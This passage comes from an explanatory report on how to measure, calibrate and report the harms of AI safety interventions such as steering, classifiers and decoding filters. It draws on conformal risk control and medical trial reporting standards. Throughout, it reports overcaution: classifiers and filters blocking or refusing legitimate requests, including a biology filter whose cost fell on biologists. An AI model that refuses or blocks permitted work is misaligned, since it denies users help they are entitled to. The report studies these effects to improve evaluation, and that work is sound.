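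A test of short questions would miss the harm from blocking an agent partway through a task. The tester should record whether the agent's task finished, how much work the block wasted, and whether the fallback model could continue from the same point.

### Rates for other deployed classifiers

Narrower classifiers can have much lower false-positive rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes a system that screens mainly for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 5,000 conversations sampled from real use, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 would contain only two or three refusals, so measuring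 the rate precisely requires a much larger sample.

The control arm of the MMLU test is a small outside check on Opus 4.8, which had its own classifiers. Opus 4.8 blocked none of the 120 questions, so its blocking rate on similar questions could be as high as 2.5%. This result is consistent with a rate of 0.05%, but also with one 40 times higher.

These rates can't be used to rank the classifiers because they were measured differently. The 0.38 points came from real conversations, the 2.5% bound came from exam questions, and Fable 5's figure of under 5% counts sessions and includes justified blocks. The classifiers also had different purposes. A filter for weapons questions can let through nearly all biology questions, while the one that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 was meant to catch most of them. To compare two classifiers fairly, a tester would run both on the same sample of real requests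 and have the same reviewers read every request that either one flagged.

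## Choose an operating point within a harm limit

Many interventions have a setting that trades harm against benefit, such as the strength of steering or the score at which a classifier blocks a request. A developer can state a limit on harm and look for the most useful setting that stays below it. However, a setting can look safer in a test than it really is.

### The calibration procedure

Suppose a company wants its steering to cause harm events on fewer than 1% of prompts, and has four steering strengths to choose from. Following the approach of *Learn then Test* (2021), it sets aside 1,000 prompts that nobody used to build or tune the safeguard. Before running anything, it decides to check the strengths from weakest to strongest. It then counts the harm events at each strength and calculates the exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate. It checks the bounds in that order and stops at the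 first one above 1%. From the strengths that passed, it picks the one with the most repairs.

| Strength | Harm events in 1,000 prompts | Upper bound | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5% | 21 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.9% | 43 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.6% | 58 |

The company would choose 0.75. If it had used the observed harm rate instead of the bound, it would have chosen full strength, where the rate was 0.9%.

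Because the order is fixed, the company doesn't need to divide the permitted 5% error among the four strengths. It can choose a strength that breaks the limit only if the first such strength in the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

Flips caused by noise also count towards the limit. If half of them were for the worse, such flips would use up about two-thirds of a 1% limit at the rate Kübler and colleagues measured at temperature 0. The company may therefore need repeated runs to decide which prompts really got worse.

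Conformal risk control is a less strict alternative. With *k* harm events in *n* cases and a limit of *α*, a setting passes if

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Full strength would pass this test, since 10/1,001 is just under 1%, but the guarantee is weaker. If the company repeated the calibration many times, the average harm rate of the chosen settings would stay within the limit, but the rate for any one of them could exceed it. A company that calibrates once and then serves millions of people probably needs confidence that the setting it chose is within the limit.

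Conformal risk control also assumes that a case harmed at one setting stays harmed at every more aggressive one. This holds for a trigger, because lowering the threshold adds interventions without changing the existing ones. It may not hold for steering strength, because stronger steering can turn a wrong answer into a correct one.

Guarantees of this kind hold regardless of how good the model is or how its data are distributed, according to the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). A poor safeguard gets a very cautious setting, or none at all. But the held-out cases must come from the same source as the cases the product will meet. The limit applies to the average across cases, so it doesn't protect any particular user or group. It also covers only harms the judge recognises. The guarantee no longer holds if the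 company changes the model or the safeguard, or if people start asking different things.

### Limit needless interventions

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance of interfering with an answer that would have been safe anyway. A small classifier uses the model's activations to estimate how likely the finished answer is to be safe, given the prompt and the text so far. If the next token would bring this estimate below a threshold *c*, the system rejects the token and tries up to 39 others. If all of them fail, it uses the one with the highest estimate. The system doesn't change an answer whose estimate never drops below *c*.

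If the estimates were perfect, the threshold alone would give a bound:

$$\text{share of safe answers disturbed}\;\le\;\frac{c}{1-c}\times\text{average of }\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the unguarded model answers a prompt safely, and the average is over its safe answers. If *p* is 86% for every prompt, a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 4% of safe answers and a threshold of 0.5 at most 16%. The bound is low because few of the answers that look likely to end unsafely end safely.

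Real estimates contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues calibrate the threshold with conformal risk control. They take 1,000 held-out answers, keep those that a judge model labels safe, and record the lowest estimate that each reached. They then set *c* as high as the limit permits. With 860 safe answers and a 5% limit, *c* can disturb up to 42 of them.

The measured rate of needless interventions closely tracked the limit on all three datasets, although the paper shows this in a graph and doesn't give the rates. The benefit at each limit is less impressive. These are the results for HH-RLHF, one of the three datasets:

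| Limit on needless interventions | Answers left unchanged | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 84% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% |
| 65% | 31% | 96% |

At the 5% limit, the filter changed 17% of the answers without making the model measurably safer. If it stayed within the limit and changed no more than 5% of safe answers, those made up only about 4 of the 17 percentage points. The filter therefore probably changed most of the unsafe answers but left them unsafe. A threshold low enough to spare 95% of safe answers rules out only the tokens most likely to lead to unsafe text. On another dataset, BeaverTails, even a 25% limit didn't clearly improve safety.

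A needless intervention isn't always a harm event, because the new answer may be just as good. But some of the changes were harmful. In one published example, the unguarded model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and the filtered model began to describe one. The limit covers cases like this, since the filter can't spoil a safe answer without interfering with it. It doesn't cover damage to answers that the judge called unsafe. The judge's instructions classed any answer containing a slur as unsafe, even one that explained why the word is offensive, so the filter could ruin such an explanation without that counting toward the limit.

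### Limit the joint harm rate

A limit on the joint harm rate covers only the interventions that made things worse, not every needless one. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a limit on classifiers that had lost some of their inputs, such as a heart-recording model with fewer leads, but not on chat models. Its system, GUARD, uses similar cases to propose a corrected prediction, scores how likely the correction is to help, and applies it only if the score is above a threshold. GUARD sets the threshold by conformal risk control, so that harmful corrections occur in at most 20% of all cases. A correction is harmful if it increases the prediction error by more than a small tolerance.

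With the threshold, average joint harm stayed within the limit on all seven benchmarks, while correcting every case exceeded the limit on six of them. The threshold usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and on a test of recognising events in video and sound, the gain was 8.4 points with or without it. However, a limit of 20% is very lenient, and a chatbot would need a much lower one.

Pham Cong and colleagues warn that a low joint harm rate doesn't mean that most corrections help. For example, a safeguard with a 1% limit on joint harm could change 100 of 10,000 answers, spoil all 100, and still meet the limit. In their tests, between 17% and 32% of the applied corrections were harmful, depending on the benchmark. Lowering the limit doesn't solve this, because a system can comply by acting less often.

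A company that wants its interventions to be reliable should therefore limit the conditional harm rate as well. It can use the procedure from *Learn then Test*, calculating each bound only from cases where the safeguard acted. Showing that fewer than 5% of interventions do harm requires at least 59 interventions, none of them harmful. The company still needs the joint limit, because a safeguard with a constant conditional harm rate harms more answers as it acts more often.

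### How often the promises hold

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested a similar limit on models that choose from a list of options, for example to identify what a user is asking for. The model decides alone when its confidence is above a threshold and passes other cases to a person. The threshold is meant to ensure that at least 95% or 99% of the decisions the model makes alone are correct. This is a limit on a conditional error rate, but the errors are wrong decisions rather than harm from a safety filter.

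The researchers drew thousands of calibration samples, chose a threshold from each, and checked it against the full set of cases. They counted a guarantee as violated when clearly more than 5% of the thresholds fell short. Choosing the threshold by observed accuracy violated the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, while using *Learn then Test* violated it in none.

In the main comparison, wherever the target was hard enough to matter, 39% to 53% of the thresholds chosen by observed accuracy fell short of it. This is roughly what one would expect, because the method stops where observed accuracy just reaches the target, and true accuracy there is about as likely to be below the target as above it. The stricter method, *Learn then Test*, leaves more cases for people to decide. One commercial model, Jev, decided an average of 659 cases in 1,000 alone under the observed-accuracy rule and 478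 under *Learn then Test*.

In those 190 evaluations, the calibration cases came from the same source as the test cases. The guarantee proved fragile when they didn't:

- On new items from the same collection, *Learn then Test* broke the promise in two of six cases. In one of them, accuracy had fallen only from 97.5% to 96.5%, but 30% of the thresholds missed a 99% target.
- When the researchers calibrated Jev in English, it kept a 95% promise in only 8 of 51 other language versions.
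- Another model, fine-tuned for the task and calibrated on clean text, broke the promise in 11 of 12 tests with typing errors.

GUARD had the same weakness. Pham Cong and colleagues fitted and calibrated it for a hand-movement classifier with few electrodes, then used it unchanged with many electrodes. Harm reached 52% of cases, although the limit was 20%. A company should therefore recalibrate after every change to the product and keep labelling fresh samples of real requests to detect when its users change.

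### Weigh harm against benefit

If several settings meet the limit, the company has to compare their benefits. The simplest measure is the number of repairs per harm event. GUARD corrected between 1.4 and 8 wrong predictions for every correct prediction it made wrong, depending on the benchmark. This ratio falls when the model makes fewer errors to begin with, and it gives every error the same weight, however serious.

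Doctors often use the number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to have a bad outcome. It equals one divided by the increase in risk. A paired test of a chatbot allows a more direct version, one divided by the harm rate. In the earlier invented test, with 50 harm events and 80 repairs in 1,000 prompts, the intervention spoils one answer in 20 and repairs one in 12 or 13. The medical version uses the net change. Bad answers fell by 3 percentage points overall, so the test has no number needed to harm by that definition. Anyone who quotes the number should say which version it is.

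The number is also harder to read than the harm rate and its interval when the effect is uncertain. In *PresenceBench*, the estimate is one extra safety failure in every 14 or 15 answers, with a confidence interval that runs from one extra in about six, through no effect, to one fewer in about 170.

Severity weights state how many minor harms are as bad as one grave harm. With such a weight, a developer can calculate a threshold directly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* gives the rule for a model that can ask a person to review a case. If a wrong action costs *C*ₑ and a review costs *C*ᵣ, the model should act alone only when its probability of being right is above

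$$1-\frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

The threshold is 90% if a wrong action is as bad as 10 reviews, and 99% if it is as bad as 100. The rule depends on accurate probabilities. With a ratio of 100, one model's errors and reviews together were as bad as 3.04 reviews per case. Adjusting the model's overconfident probabilities reduced this to 1.28.

Weights also determine how many cases a person should review. Having a person review the 10% of cases where Jev was least confident removed 32 of its 53 errors, which took about three reviews per error. The next 10% took about six reviews per error. Someone who considers a wrong action as bad as five reviews should therefore stop after the first 10%.

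### When more harm events are the better choice

Suppose a company compares two safeguards for a health chatbot with the unguarded model on the same 10,000 questions. Repeated runs have confirmed that the changes are not noise flips.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary warnings added (grade 1) | 20 | 140 |
| Correct doses made wrong (grade 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong doses corrected (grade 3) | 2 | 15 |
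| Answers per harm event | 500 | 71 |
| Repairs per harm event | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Safeguard B causes seven times as many harm events as A, and its ratio of repairs to harm events is almost the same. A 1% limit on all harm events would rule B out. But B leaves users with 12 fewer wrong doses than A does, and 120 more unnecessary warnings. B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong dose is worse than 10 unnecessary warnings, as almost everyone surely does.

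A separate limit for each grade would avoid rejecting B. The company could allow unnecessary warnings on up to 2% of answers and newly wrong doses on up to 0.05%. B passes both, with upper bounds of about 1.6% and 0.047%. The company can test each limit at the full 5% level, because a safeguard has to pass both.

### Trading harms between different people

The calculation in favour of B adds up harms to different people. A patient who accepts the risks of an operation also stands to gain from it, but the user whose correct dose B replaced with a wrong one gained nothing, because the 15 corrected doses went to other people. One person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss, an objection philosophers call the separateness of persons. The company also caused the new error, while the 15 errors it prevented would have happened without the safeguard. Many people think that causing harm is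 worse than failing to prevent it.

Another troubling consequence of adding harms together is that, with any fixed weight, enough unnecessary warnings would outweigh a death. Some people hold instead that no number of trivial harms can outweigh a grave one. Taken strictly, their view would require a company to accept any amount of inconvenience for the slightest reduction in serious risk, a tradeoff hardly anyone makes in ordinary life.

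The best defense of B is that nobody knows in advance who the unlucky user will be. If the risks are the same for everyone, each user has a 15 in 10,000 chance that B will correct a wrong dose and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will introduce one. Each user would therefore have good reason to choose B.

The reply fails if the company can tell who will bear the harm. If B's new errors occur mainly in Japanese, Japanese speakers may be worse off with B even though users as a whole are safer. Anthropic's broad biology filter raised a similar problem, because it protected the public but the harm fell largely on biologists. A company may still decide that such a policy is justified, but it can't defend the decision by saying everyone affected would have chosen it.

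Setting a separate limit for each group partly solves this problem. In a test of emotion recognition with different inputs missing, a single GUARD threshold kept overall harm below the 20% limit, but harm reached 29% for one pattern of missing inputs. With a separate threshold for each pattern, the highest rate was 19%. But each group needs enough held-out cases of its own, and these are hardest to get for the smallest groups.

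## Report the harms of an intervention

After a company tests its safeguard and chooses a setting, it still has to report what harm the test found or could have missed. Medicine has had detailed guidance on this since 2004, because trial reports often described a treatment's benefits carefully but included little about its harms.

### What medicine asks for

CONSORT is a checklist of what to include in the report of a randomized trial. At first it included very little about harms. *Better Reporting of Harms in Randomized Trials* (Ioannidis, Evans and colleagues, 2004) added ten recommendations. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced these with an updated list. The main checklist now includes parts of that list, as *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains.

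Investigators should define the harms they are looking for before the trial and report how and when they looked. The method can greatly change the count. Ioannidis and colleagues describe trials that compared newer anti-inflammatory drugs with older ones. These trials found more than ten times as many ulcers as earlier trials that compared the older drugs with placebo. The later trials used regular endoscopy and a more sensitive definition of an ulcer. A trial can also miss harms by looking too early. The blood thinner heparin can cause a clotting disorder 5 to 14 days after treatment starts, but one trial looked for it only on days 1 to 5 after surgery.

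The report should then give the number of people analysed in each group and the number harmed, by type and severity. Junqueira and colleagues advise against listing only harms above some threshold, such as 5% of patients, and warn that broad categories can hide serious harms among mild ones. They also recommend reporting a zero for harms that nobody suffered. In one of their examples, a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide with about 4,700 patients in each group, severe low blood sugar affected 31 patients on the drug and 55 on placebo. This is a relative reduction of 44% but an absolute reduction of only half a percentage point. Nobody in either group developed thyroid cancer, and the table includes that result with an interval of 0.1 percentage points either way.

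A trial report should give a separate count of patients who withdraw, because people often leave a trial when a treatment harms them. Some trials also begin with a run-in period, in which everyone takes the drug and the investigators exclude those who react badly. A report that omits these exclusions makes the drug look safer than it is.

Finally, the guidance discourages the word "safe". Ioannidis and colleagues define safety as substantive evidence that harm is absent and complain that authors often use the word when they merely have no evidence of harm.

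Clinical trials have followed the 2004 recommendations poorly. Across 522 trials, the share that met each recommendation ranged from 9% to 69%, and reporting improved only slightly after the recommendations were published. Companies publish many tests of AI safeguards themselves, without a journal editor to enforce a checklist, so their reporting could easily be worse.

### Which rules carry over to language models

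A tester can adopt several of these rules unchanged by defining harms in advance, hiding from the judges which arm each answer came from, and reporting every severity grade, including zero counts. For health advice, a tester can also borrow existing definitions of harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI medical advice, based its ratings of patient harm on definitions from the World Health Organization.

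Other rules need a translation.

| In a medical trial | In a test of a language model |
|---|---|
| Number of patients | Number of different prompts, and of runs per prompt |
| Treatment as patients actually received it | Model version, settings, and how often the intervention acted |
| Patients who withdrew | Runs that crashed, timed out or got no label |
| Patients excluded during a run-in period | Prompts that the tester dropped or used to adjust the safeguard |
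| Length of follow-up | Number of turns in a conversation, or steps in an agent's task |

The second row matters more for AI than for drugs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that measure how access to AI affects people, but it identifies a problem that also applies to tests of a model's answers. Existing guidelines mostly assume that a treatment stays the same, while AI systems change whenever a developer updates the model or rewrites its prompt. A report should therefore give the exact version and the dates of the test. Outsiders who can't get the model itself also need its prompts and logs.

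Publishing the paired answers would also help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a reanalysis of patient-level data from six trials of the drug gabapentin, which found important harms that the published reports had left out. A company may have to withhold answers that contain dangerous instructions, but it can publish the rest.

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guidance for trial protocols, distinguishes an adverse event, which the treatment may or may not have caused, from an adverse effect, which it did cause. It notes that the two are hard to tell apart in an individual patient. With a language model, repeated paired runs largely remove this difficulty, so the report should separate harms the intervention caused from noise flips.

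A report can state its denominator in one sentence. For example, *CIVeX* (2026), which describes a system that checks an AI agent's actions before they run, specifies that its limit covers the joint probability that the system allows an action and the action is harmful, not the conditional rate.

A company that uses steering to make answers safer can reasonably call it a safety method. But the company should replace the claim "Our steering is safe" with a harm rate and its bound.

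### A precedent from AI evaluation

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) propose a "claim-safe protocol", which ties each conclusion to the evidence needed to justify it. They tried it on a simulator, not a language model. The simulator runs a decision-making policy with 24 components, and an evaluator tries to detect faults that the researchers planted in them. The evaluator makes a "false admission" if it finds a stable sign of a fault in a component that has none.

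A rule set before the main test required the 95% upper bound on the share of components with a false admission to be at most 20%. Four components produced too little data to score. The other 20 had no false admissions, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%, and the protocol's output was "SAFETY CONFIRMED".

Zhu and Chang based the decision on the 20 components. The simulator ran under three levels of demand, so these components gave 54 combinations of component and demand level, none of which had a false admission. Treating the combinations as independent would have lowered the bound to 5.4%, which Zhu and Chang reported only as a description.

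They also paired every conclusion with an inference that readers must not draw from it. In this case, readers must not infer that the evaluator has a false-alarm rate of 5%. They explained that the result doesn't mean the evaluator has no false positives, and that it guarantees nothing about new kinds of component. They gave coverage and the other findings separate entries, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another.

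With a tolerance of 20%, "confirmed" is a fair word if the claim is only that the rate is below 20%. At a true rate of 20%, a clean result on 20 components would happen about 1% of the time. But an evaluator that raised false alarms on 10% of components would still have about a 12% chance of passing. The design also couldn't have supported a much stricter claim. Even if all 24 components had been scored without a false admission, the bound would have been 11.7%, so no evaluator could have met a 10% tolerance. Fixing the tolerance in advance stops researchers from loosening it after a bad result, but it doesn't make the tolerance strict enough to be useful.

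Zhu and Chang call the 20% an operational tolerance for this experiment, not a general standard. They don't explain why a false admission on one component in five would be acceptable. It might be if each one took up ten minutes of an engineer's time, but the same tolerance would be far too high for a safeguard that could worsen medical advice.

The four unscored components are another reason for caution. If the evaluator had raised a false alarm on all four, the false-alarm rate across the 24 components would be 17%. According to the paper, rarely used components are the most likely to go unscored, which can hide failures that affect small groups of users.

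The method is a good model for other reports, but the label could be mistaken for a general finding of safety. "False-admission rate below 20% on the 20 components scored" would have been clearer and just as easy to print.

### Rewriting "we observed no harmful interventions"

The company in the opening example could truthfully write "we observed no harmful interventions" about its 200 prompts. It could also write this about a safeguard that never switched on. A full report might read as follows, with invented details where the example had none:

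> We compared our chatbot with and without steering, using the same model, system prompt and classifiers at temperature 0. After we had finished adjusting the steering, our staff wrote 150 harmless and 50 harmful prompts, with no shared templates. We ran each prompt once with steering and twice without, and all 600 runs finished and received a label. Before the test, we defined a harm event as an acceptable answer that became unacceptable with steering. An answer was unacceptable if it gave dangerous help, contained serious factual errors or garbled text, or refused a harmless request. We did not count smaller losses, such as unnecessary warnings. A judge model labelled the answers without information about which ones had steering. In a separate check against human labels, it detected 30 of 50 known harm events. Steering acted on 12 of the 200 prompts. The judge found no harm events, and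 three unacceptable answers became acceptable. Allowing for harms that the judge would miss, we estimate that the harm rate could be as high as 2.5% of all prompts like these, and 37% of those on which steering acts (one-sided 95% bounds). Between the two runs without steering, one answer went from acceptable to unacceptable by chance. We did not test jailbreaks, long conversations or agentic tasks. Ten prompts were in Japanese and the rest in English, and the harm rate in Japanese could be as high as 43%. Our prompts are not a random sample of customer requests, and steering may act more often on real ones.

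These bounds are based on a judge sensitivity of exactly 60%. If the sensitivity were 46%, the low end of the plausible range, the bounds would be 3.2% and 48%. A cautious company would publish those bounds too.

Few companies will enjoy printing "37%", but leaving the figure out would hide the weakest part of the evidence.

Many people will read only the summary. Junqueira and colleagues make the same point about the abstracts of medical papers, where vague phrases such as "well tolerated" are common. The company's one-sentence summary could be: "Steering acted on 12 of 200 test prompts and caused no harm that our judge detected, but it could still be harming up to 37% of the answers it changes."

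### A checklist for readers

Often the published claim is all that a reader has. These questions help to show how much it is worth:

- What did the company compare the safeguard with: the unguarded model, an earlier safeguard or a refusal?
- How many times did the safeguard act? If it did no harm, dividing 3 by that number gives a rough upper bound on the conditional harm rate, however many conversations the test covered.
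- Were the cases different prompts, or repeated runs and rewordings of a few?
- What counted as harm, and did the company decide this before the test?
- How many known harms did the judge catch? If the company doesn't say, the true bound is higher than the published one by an unknown amount.
- Does the claim concern individual answers, or only an average such as a benchmark score?
- Did the company drop any cases, or tune the safeguard on the same prompts?
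- Which languages, users and kinds of task did the test leave out? Someone who belongs to one of those groups should treat the safeguard as untested.
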